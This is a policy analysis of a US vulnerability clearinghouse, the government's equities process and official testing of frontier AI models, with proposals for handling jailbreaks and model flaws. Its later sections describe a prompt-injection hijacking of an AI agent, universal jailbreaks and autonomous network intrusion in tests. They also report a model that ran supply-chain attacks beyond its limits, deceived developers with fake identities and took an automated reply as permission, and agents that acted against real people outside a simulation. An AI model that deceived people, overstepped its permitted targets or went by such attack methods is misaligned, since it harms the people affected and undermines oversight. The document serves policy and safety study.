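Gold Eagle will probably see only a small share of the flaws that AI finds. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security firm Chainguard, expected people to keep reporting flaws directly to the software's maker and to involve Gold Eagle only when a flaw needed national coordination. OpenAI went directly to PHP's maintainers in August, a month after Gold Eagle opened. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the CVE Program has also given OpenAI and Anthropic temporary authority to assign official identifiers to some of the flaws their models find. The two companies therefore need a government intermediary less.

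Katie Moussouris, who now runs a firm that advises on disclosure, thought CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size and that reports could wait weeks or months. She also doubted that finding flaws was the main problem. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she noted that makers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws on Anthropic's public dashboard, though she complained that the company wasn't keeping it up to date.

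### Who controls the clearinghouse

The order gives the Treasury the lead, but accounts differ on how the agencies share the work. The launch statement from the White House (2026) credits the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War jointly. The Record placed Gold Eagle inside the Treasury, with the other agencies in support, while an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein described all three as managing it. In August, CISA presented Gold Eagle as an addition to its own disclosure programme. None of these accounts establishes whether NSA staff can read incoming reports, which matters more for the equities process than which department formally leads.

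The Treasury has some claim to the job because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws. Moussouris objected that researchers and software makers had built decades of trust with CERT/CC and working relationships with CISA, and that the Treasury had neither. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding security firm Corridor, noted that Congress had made CISA responsible for telling people about flaws, and wanted the government to restaff CISA instead.

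The Treasury may also lack money for the work. It did not specifically request funds for the clearinghouse for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A store of unpatched flaws is an obvious target for foreign spies and criminals. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reported that in November hackers broke into some Treasury systems. The systems belonged to its financial crimes bureau, so the breach doesn't show that anyone reached Gold Eagle, but it could make companies more reluctant to send their unpatched flaws to a clearinghouse the Treasury leads. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, had already warned in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies might hold back without clearer legal protection.

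### Could an agency keep a reported flaw for itself?

No published rule settles this for every flaw. The order directs the clearinghouse to find and validate flaws and to coordinate fixes. Keeping a flaw for spying would conflict with that purpose, but the order does not forbid it. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a router maker could not sue under it if the NSA exploited a reported flaw.

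The 2017 charter offers some protection because it excludes researchers' findings that the government means to disclose quickly. Once the researcher's report becomes a CISA case, the board should have no vote on whether the maker hears about the flaw. But if the NSA can see the report, the exclusion doesn't stop it from using the flaw in the meantime. A two-month queue at CERT/CC could give the NSA two months of access to the foreign ministry.

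Reports that never become CISA cases are harder to classify. If Gold Eagle sets a report aside as unimportant, an NSA lawyer could argue that nobody intends to disclose the flaw quickly, so the exclusion no longer applies and the board may consider keeping the flaw secret. CISA could reply that the researcher reported the flaw to get it fixed. It could add that the researcher could tell the maker directly at any time, so the NSA could not count on the flaw staying secret.

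The risk is greater when the government finds the flaw. Under the order, the clearinghouse is to discover flaws as well as collect them, and the White House official said that Mythos would help with the search. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* also describes a system for findings from both government and industry. If a government engineer found the router flaw with Mythos, the discovery would be hard to classify as "security researcher activity" under the charter. The ordinary rule would require the agency to submit the flaw to the board, which could vote to withhold it. No outside researcher could force disclosure by going public.

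The clearest limit on offensive use may come from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Gold Eagle relies on. The act protects companies from lawsuits over the security information they share, and it restricts what agencies may do with that information, including details of a flaw. Agencies may use it to protect computer systems, identify cyber threats, respond to threats of death or serious harm, and investigate certain crimes. An official might argue that spying on foreign hackers protects American systems, but would have more trouble arguing the same about reading a defence ministry's messages.

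This protection applies only to information that companies and researchers share under the act, so it would not cover a flaw the government found itself. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. If it expired, its limits would still apply to information shared before then, but not to later reports.

DHS, which represents CISA on the equities board, may also be gaining more reasons to want flaws kept secret. *Policy Pulse* (2026) listed a deadline of about 11 October for DHS and the Justice Department to write procedures for a private-sector offensive cyber programme. If DHS helps run such a programme, it will have an interest in flaws that companies can exploit.

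### How the government tests new models

The order's testing arrangement applies to "frontier" models, the most capable that developers have built. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had until 1 August to design classified tests of how well a model can hack and to set a threshold. The NSA's director consults CISA, the National Cyber Director and others, then decides which models exceed the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".

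Developers can choose whether to take part. Those that do can ask the government whether an unreleased model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as power companies. The government and the developer choose those partners together. A draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for review, but the White House shortened the period after the industry objected that it would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

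The order provides for access by "the Federal Government" but doesn't name the agencies that would get it. The NSA seems certain to be one, since its director needs the results to make a decision. CISA also has a good claim, because the order separately directs it to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate, and it can't advise them well about a model it has never used.

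The order gives the Commerce Department a small role, although the department already tests unreleased AI models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does so under voluntary agreements with developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the evaluations cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. The order concerns only cyber abilities, and it names NIST as an adviser without mentioning CAISI. If the NSA takes over the cyber tests, CAISI could still be the main government tester for biological and chemical risks.

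The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not guarantee anyone access to the results. CISA should see at least some results because it helps design the tests and advises on which models qualify, but hospitals and the public have no such role. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier NIST agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not require public results either.

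The administration has also intervened outside this voluntary system. In June it forced Anthropic to take Mythos and another model, Claude Fable 5, offline over security worries, then relaxed the order a few weeks later. Executive Order 14409 rules out using its testing provisions to require a licence for new models, but after the June intervention a developer might reasonably worry about what would happen if it refused a test.

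The people in charge of AI policy have changed since the summer. Gizmodo reported that in October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". If the force gets a role in testing, intelligence officials could have even more say over it. The order also requires agencies to consult the National Cyber Director, now Kirsten Davies.

### Testing models and using them

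The NSA tests models for danger and also has uses for them in its own operations. The Congressional Research Service expects the 30-day review to give agencies time to examine models for "offensive and defensive cyber applications". Three days after signing the order, Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals".

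The NSA also has a working relationship with at least one developer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved in March to remove Anthropic from military work after a dispute over safety limits in its contracts. The NSA, part of his department, kept working with the company, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). This does not show that the NSA has used a model in an operation, let alone one it received for testing.

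Under the order, access should come with requirements on confidentiality and use, so a developer could insist that the NSA only test an early copy of a model and not hack with it. The order leaves those terms to the voluntary framework. One person quoted by Insurance Journal asked what the government proposed to do with a model it received 30 days early, and the order contains only a general answer about promoting security.

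Testing an AI model can also reveal flaws in ordinary software. If NSA staff tested a new model on the hospital router's code and it found the flaw, the agency would normally have to submit the flaw to the equities board. The unsigned digest *IC Technology & Surveillance* (2026) reports that former government cyber official Morgan Adamski predicted in April that agencies would have to discuss whether to disclose or keep the flaws that Mythos finds.

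Secrecy terms could keep such a flaw from the board. The order calls for "nondisclosure requirements" when a developer gives the government access to a model, and the charter lets agreements with partners exclude flaws from review. If the terms covered everything the model found, the NSA might argue that this exclusion applied. A developer could prevent this by requiring testers to report any flaws to the software's makers.

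### CISA's influence over flaws and models

CISA has a stronger position in Gold Eagle than on the equities board, judged by the five signs of influence. Reports that qualify become CISA's own cases, so it sees the technical details. Its analysts can also ask the router's maker about the flaw, which they can't do while the board is deciding whether to keep it secret. If the new platform works as planned, CISA will manage its own case records, whereas the NSA keeps the board's. Staff losses could still leave CISA with too few people to use these advantages.

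CISA can also decide on its own to tell a maker about a flaw. The published rules don't require it to ask the Treasury or the NSA first, and they give neither agency a clear right to stop it. CISA has much less control over which flaws Gold Eagle ranks as urgent. There is no public example of CISA changing a ranking or getting a flaw fixed over another agency's objection.

After a maker issues a patch, CISA can order civilian federal agencies to install it. A recent CISA directive requires those agencies to rank patches by risk, but it doesn't bind hospitals or other private organisations, which CISA can only advise on what to patch first. Moussouris argued that a central clearinghouse could not choose one order of patches that would be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency.

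CISA's position in model testing is weaker. It helps write the tests, so it could argue for a lower threshold that would cover more models. But it cannot overrule the NSA's director on whether a particular model qualifies. Its analysts would need access to the model and the classified results to challenge the director's assessment. CAISI's specialists could help if they had the same access. Neither CISA nor the NSA can use the order to stop a company from releasing a model.

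CISA may have more influence over who gets a model early. The order does not specify which agency will represent the government when it and a developer choose the trusted partners, but CISA knows best which hospitals and utilities are badly exposed. CISA could get a model to them before attackers have it, although a small utility would also need someone with time to use it.

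## Applying an equities review to model flaws and dangerous capabilities

If an agency finds a weakness while testing an AI model, Executive Order 14409 does not require it to tell the developer. Any other duty to do so would depend mostly on how officials read the 2017 charter, which the White House published five years before the release of ChatGPT.

### Whether the charter already covers AI models

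An agency that tests a model may find an ordinary software flaw in the product around it. In July 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was examining ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found. CAISI first thought attackers could not use them because other protections blocked them. It then combined the flaws with a hijacking technique that tricks an AI agent into following a stranger's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

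The charter plainly covers the two software flaws. CAISI told the developer about them and probably did not need the board's approval if the charter's exemption for quickly disclosed research applies to government researchers. The hijacking technique is harder to classify because it relies on how the model responds to text. A board that reviewed only the software might have rated both flaws harmless, as CAISI's team did at first.

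Another possible discovery is a weakness in the model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to block some of those the models don't refuse. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that the model answers anyway. The charter's definition of a vulnerability, which CERT/CC reproduces, begins with "a weakness in an information system or its components" and gives security procedures as an example. A jailbreak seems to fit this definition, because a commercial model is part of an information system and its filters are much like security procedures.

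The charter's exclusion for misuse of a device's available features fits jailbreaks poorly, because the user is defeating a control that the developer installed. An NSA lawyer could reply that a jailbreak is only text typed into a box meant for text, but the attacker in the hospital router example also only sends a message to a device that is supposed to receive messages. Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that jailbreaks were among the problems they most often declared out of scope. This gives the lawyer's reply some support, but vendors write those policies to decide which reports they will handle, which has little to do with what a spy agency may keep secret.

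The charter also limits the process to flaws that are not publicly known, and it counts a flaw as publicly known if the vendor is aware of it. Every developer knows that jailbreaks exist, and Anthropic says that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). This general knowledge does not make each new jailbreak publicly known, just as Microsoft's knowledge that Windows contains mistakes does not make every mistake in it publicly known. Once a developer learns of a particular jailbreak, however, the process no longer applies, even if the developer has not managed to block it.

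The exclusion for products built without security features matters most for open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can run and alter a copy. If the developer included no safeguards, an agency that gets the model to answer dangerous questions has not found a flaw under the charter's definition. A hidden weakness that lets an outsider take control of someone else's copy should still count as one.

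Finally, a test may reveal a dangerous capability, such as breaking into networks without human help. That capability falls outside the charter because the model is working as its developer built it, and the weaknesses are in the networks. If the model used an unknown Windows flaw during the test, the agency would have to submit the flaw but not the model's ability to find it.

*Securing AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, raises the question of whether governments are obliged to disclose weaknesses they know about in machine-learning systems. The American government does not appear to have published an answer, though the VEP's classified annex or an internal legal opinion may already settle how agencies treat jailbreaks.

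### Four premises, tested on three invented cases

The software process assumes that the government knows about a flaw the developer doesn't, that someone can fix it, that secrecy gives the state an advantage, and that telling the developer protects more people than it endangers. A board is useful when disclosure and secrecy both have benefits. Agencies could disclose everything if secrecy had no value, and telling the developer would achieve little if nobody could fix the flaw.

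| Premise | A way past an American model's safeguards | A hidden weakness in a foreign open-weight model | An unreleased model that can attack networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government knows more than the developer | Yes, though perhaps not for long | Yes, unless the developer planted it | Only in part |
| Someone can fix it | Usually, and for every user at once | Only in new copies | Not with a patch |
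| Secrecy helps the state | Little, with one important exception | Possibly a great deal | Early use helps, but hiding the result from the developer does not |
| Telling the developer protects more people than it endangers | Almost certainly | Doubtful | Yes, but others need to know too |

### A way past an American model's safeguards

Suppose NSA analysts discover wording that makes an American company's model help with hacking tasks it should refuse. The wording works for many different requests, which makes it a "universal" jailbreak.

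Other people could soon find a jailbreak of their own. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that the time AISI needed had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. But a few hours is still far shorter than the years that the exploits in the RAND study typically stayed secret.

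These times do not show how often two teams find the same jailbreak, which nobody seems to have measured. Research described by Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. An NSA official could argue that with so many, reporting one would make little difference. But Barton-Cooper, a research manager, and Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, say that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

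A fix would also reach users faster than most software patches, because the developer runs the model on its own servers and can change it for every customer at once. This mostly removes the risk that attackers will study a patch before hospitals install it.

The fix may still make the model less useful to defenders. According to CNAS, Anthropic made the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 cautious, knowing that they would sometimes block harmless requests. Axios reported Katie Moussouris as saying that no fix for a jailbreak of that model would leave it equally useful to people defending networks. CISA might therefore hesitate too if hospitals were using the model to check their own systems.

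Telling one company about the jailbreak may not be enough. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* explains that flaws in one model often appear in others with similar training data or designs. The NSA would need to test the jailbreak on rival models and tell each affected developer, and every extra recipient would increase the chance of a leak.

The agency would give up little by disclosing the jailbreak. If it wants hacking help from the model, it can ask the developer for a version without safeguards, as AISI has used in its tests. A developer might refuse some uses. Anthropic, for example, declined to lift its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). But getting around a supplier's terms would be a poor reason to leave a dangerous jailbreak available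 to everyone else.

Keeping an ordinary jailbreak secret has almost no value, so even a small risk of harm favours disclosure. The exception is a weakness that lets the NSA control someone else's AI agent. If a foreign official used the model to sort email, a hijacking technique like CAISI's could expose the official's messages. That would have real intelligence value, but the same technique would threaten American users of the product.

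The Fable 5 episode shows that officials can also mishandle a jailbreak by acting on it too bluntly. In June 2026 they heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had bypassed the model's safeguards. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and take the model offline, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it, and the company then withdrew it from the public. The administration cited a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic said there was only "verbal evidence" of a possible narrow jailbreak. If Anthropic was right, the government restricted the model over a problem that nobody had documented for the company.

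Any duty to disclose should require enough detail for the developer to reproduce the problem. Disclosure should also be separate from any decision to punish the developer. Cyber experts told Axios that companies afraid of punishment might remove abilities that defenders already rely on.

### A hidden weakness in a foreign open-weight model

Suppose an American intelligence agency discovers a hidden weakness in a free model from a Chinese company that lets an outsider extract documents users have given the model. A foreign defence ministry uses the model to summarise reports, and several American hospitals use it to summarise patient notes.

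The weakness could be an accident, or the company could have planted it. If the company planted it, a literal reading of the charter's definition would make the weakness "publicly known" because the vendor is aware of it. It would then never go before the board, even though none of the victims has heard of it. Officials may read the definition more sensibly, but no published guidance shows that they do.

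If the flaw was an accident, the company could correct its next version but could not recall the copies already running in hospitals, so someone would have to persuade each hospital to replace its copy. It is unclear whether China's 48-hour reporting rule covers the model. If it does, telling the company could also inform the Chinese state, and disclosure might help Chinese intelligence before it helped any hospital.

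Secrecy would be worth far more to the NSA here than with the ordinary jailbreak, because the NSA could not get the ministry's documents through any contract. Open-weight models are also capable enough for serious work. AISI found that recent ones performed about as well on hacking tasks as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

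CISA could agree that the company should not be told about the flaw and still argue for protecting hospitals. It could advise hospitals, without mentioning the flaw, to keep patient records out of the model. The advice might not raise much suspicion, since officials have other reasons to discourage hospitals from using Chinese software. CISA would have to find out which hospitals use the model, but free software leaves no sales records.

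Morgan Adamski, the former Cyber Command official, predicted "a real equity conversation" about the kind of conflict this case presents. She told Nextgov that if the United States exploits something in an adversary's network, it has to be able to defend its own infrastructure against the same thing. An equities board is well suited to such a case, but a decision that protected every American hospital would still count as retention if nobody told the developer about the weakness.

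Civilian testers could undo a decision to keep the weakness secret. CAISI and AISI have jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and a similar project might uncover the weakness. CAISI's staff might then publish it by accident unless they knew that the NSA had already submitted it for review.

### An unreleased model that can attack networks

Suppose a classified test shows that a developer's unreleased model can break into a well-defended network without human help. AISI published a similar result for two OpenAI models in December 2026.

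Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's NCSC helped review the design. The builders planted no route for an attacker to find. AISI told each model to take administrative control of the research systems and gave it no further guidance. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

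The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were there to respond, and a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

In the hypothetical case, the developer would already know much of what the agency knew, since it built the model and presumably tested it. The agency might know more if it had tested the model on a copy of a government network or with a classified technique. Telling the developer what the agency found would reveal little about American spying unless the test itself revealed something.

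No patch would remove the danger without also removing skills that defenders use. The developer could delay the release, strengthen the safeguards or limit access. Network owners could also prepare. Haigh's advice, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, included dealing with vulnerabilities within hours and taking offline any old systems that nobody can patch or monitor. A small hospital could not do that overnight, so an early warning would help it even without details of the model.

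The NSA could gain from using the model before its adversaries had anything similar. That advantage depends on who has access to the model, so the NSA could have it even if the developer knew the test result. The NSA might want the developer to delay the public release while the agency kept its own access. CISA might want the same delay so that hospitals could prepare, or it might want hospitals' security firms to have the model at once. Outsiders could not tell from a two-month delay which agency had asked for it.

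Agencies reviewing a dangerous capability would have to agree on who gets early access, whom to warn and how much to publish. A vote to disclose or retain would not settle most of these questions, so dangerous capabilities need a separate procedure, although the same officials could run it.

### What a British tester has published

AISI is part of Britain's science and technology department, not GCHQ, although it works with the NCSC. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release and published its findings on 28 September 2026. The tests placed the model in a simulation with a limited set of permitted targets and measured how often it carried out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install.

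GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. Some complete attacks still occurred after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit. The model often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

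AISI published the test's limits alongside the rates. OpenAI's filters for blocking hacking were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. AISI thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

A second opinion was useful here because other tests suggested that the newer model was safer. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a different simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra drew 34 serious warnings across 54,218 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol drew 73. The results can both be correct because the tests measured different things.

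The example shows that a government tester can publish rates, conditions and doubts about a dangerous model without giving attackers a method. It is weaker evidence of how AISI would treat a secret that British intelligence wanted to keep, because GCHQ would gain little by hiding that a model attacks targets outside its permitted limits. AISI would face a much harder test if it found a reliable way to hijack an AI agent used by a foreign ministry, and no public case shows what it would do. Readers also cannot tell from AISI's publications what it has left out.

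AISI's post did not prevent the release either. It came 25 days after OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's testing and risks. AISI may have influenced the safeguards privately before then, but the date of its post is not evidence that it did.

AISI has also disclosed an embarrassing failure of its own. During a routine test in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside the simulation. AISI released a technical report on the incident while still investigating, and in October it published a study of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved that way.

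### Proposals for an AI equities process

Very few people have proposed a formal review of whether the government may keep a model flaw secret. Most published proposals concern how researchers should report flaws to developers or how developers should report to the government.

Hayum's proposal in CNAS comes closest. He wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process that would take in reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models, share information within the government and authorise public disclosure. The process would rate each jailbreak on four scales:

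- how many kinds of request it works for;
- whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that an AI agent carries out;
- how dangerous the resulting information or behaviour is;
- how many people could obtain or reproduce it.

These scales would give a defensive agency better arguments than the charter's general questions. But Hayum gives CISA no role and does not say what should happen if the NSA wants to keep a jailbreak for its own use. As co-manager, the NSA would help decide when to tell the public about a jailbreak it might be exploiting. Requiring the agencies to tell the developer before they discuss publication would remove much of that conflict of interest.

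Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give the work to an independent clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would grade jailbreaks, notify all affected developers and "relevant government entities" at the same time, and keep the details secret for a limited period while developers worked on fixes. It would then help researchers publish, and it would report how long each developer took. Their criticism of the current system draws partly on Barton-Cooper's own experience. In October 2025 he emailed what is now SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

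If the NSA were among the government recipients of simultaneous notice, it would hold a working jailbreak throughout the secrecy period, a weakness the paper does not discuss. The clearinghouse could avoid this by sending the government a severity rating first and the full method only after a fix, unless an agency needed the method sooner to protect someone.

Secrecy agreements are a problem here too, because they may prevent researchers from warning CISA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that pay for some kinds of jailbreak but bar participants from revealing their findings without permission. Researchers outside these programmes can use FLARE-AI, which a group of universities released in July 2026, to send reports about AI models to CERT/CC. Stanford researchers have also called for a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearinghouse for information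 on known AI flaws and developers' efforts to fix them.

The America First Policy Institute wants developers to tell the government about any system, at any stage of development, that matches or exceeds their most capable one, as measured by the classified tests under Executive Order 14409. Agencies would then learn more about unreleased models, so a rule on what they must tell developers in return would be more important.

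### Choosing the rules

A review of model flaws would first need a rule on who must submit them. The rule should cover every agency that tests, buys or uses models, including CAISI and the FBI. An agency that buys a jailbreak should have to obtain enough detail to describe it. Otherwise it could give the FBI's reason for not submitting the iPhone method, which was that it lacked the technical details. A nondisclosure agreement with a developer should not exempt a flaw in that developer's own model, because the agreement is meant to keep the developer's secrets from other people.

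Some critics of secrecy would object to creating such a review, because an agency that kept a flaw could then claim official approval. Their objection has some support, since Tom Bossert cited the software process in defending the NSA after WannaCry, although nobody has shown that the board ever reviewed EternalBlue. But without a process, an agency can still keep the flaw, as the NSA did before 2010, and fewer outsiders will know.

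The objection is a good reason to limit what the board may approve. Keeping an ordinary jailbreak of an American model secret has so little value that a fixed duty to tell the developer within a few days would be better than a vote. The board could then consider only flaws with a real intelligence use, such as ways to hijack a target's AI agent or hidden weaknesses in foreign models.

One reason to have a civilian chair the review is that those at risk are mostly customers, patients and companies. Another is that the NSA has an interest in using some of the flaws it would judge. But the NSA also has skilled hackers and intelligence that it cannot share widely. It may know that a foreign service has already found the same weakness, or that an operation depends on it. A civilian chair without that information could make a dangerous mistake.

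The NSA's secret knowledge is a good reason to consult it, but does not require giving it the final decision. In Britain, the chair usually comes from the NCSC and can draw on GCHQ's intelligence. Some of the NSA's secrets, such as evidence that a foreign service already knows about the weakness, would also strengthen the case for disclosure. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows that civilian agencies can also have the necessary technical skill. CISA could chair the review, with CAISI and the NSA as technical advisers, provided it had staff with security clearances and access to the models and test results. If staff cuts left nobody free to examine the cases, CISA would depend on the NSA's account even as chair.

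A jailbreak may be only a page of text and is easy to copy, so giving the complete method to every member would make a leak more likely. One secure office could hold the methods, while CISA kept its own record of what each agency recommended, what the board decided and when the decision would expire. CISA could then check compliance without asking the NSA for the file.

The charter requires a yearly reassessment, but permission to keep a model flaw secret should expire much sooner. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, so a weakness that affects one company's product today could affect many freely available models within a year. Permission could lapse after 90 days unless the board voted to renew it, so CISA would not have to win a vote to end the secrecy. The board could review the case earlier whenever the developer released a new version.

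Appeals automatically favour secrecy under the charter, and this should change. For a flaw in an American model, the rules could let disclosure go ahead after ten days unless senior officials had decided otherwise. CISA should be able to send protective advice to hospitals during any appeal. A developer kept unaware of a flaw could not appeal against that decision, so CISA or CAISI would need the right to appeal on its behalf.

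The government could publish figures covering several years on how many model flaws agencies submitted, how often the board changed their recommendations and how long it took to tell developers. For dangerous capabilities, AISI's reports on GPT-6 Astra are a workable template because they include success rates, test conditions and reasons for doubt. CISA should receive the full results before publication so it can tell hospitals and water companies which defences failed in the test and which to strengthen first.
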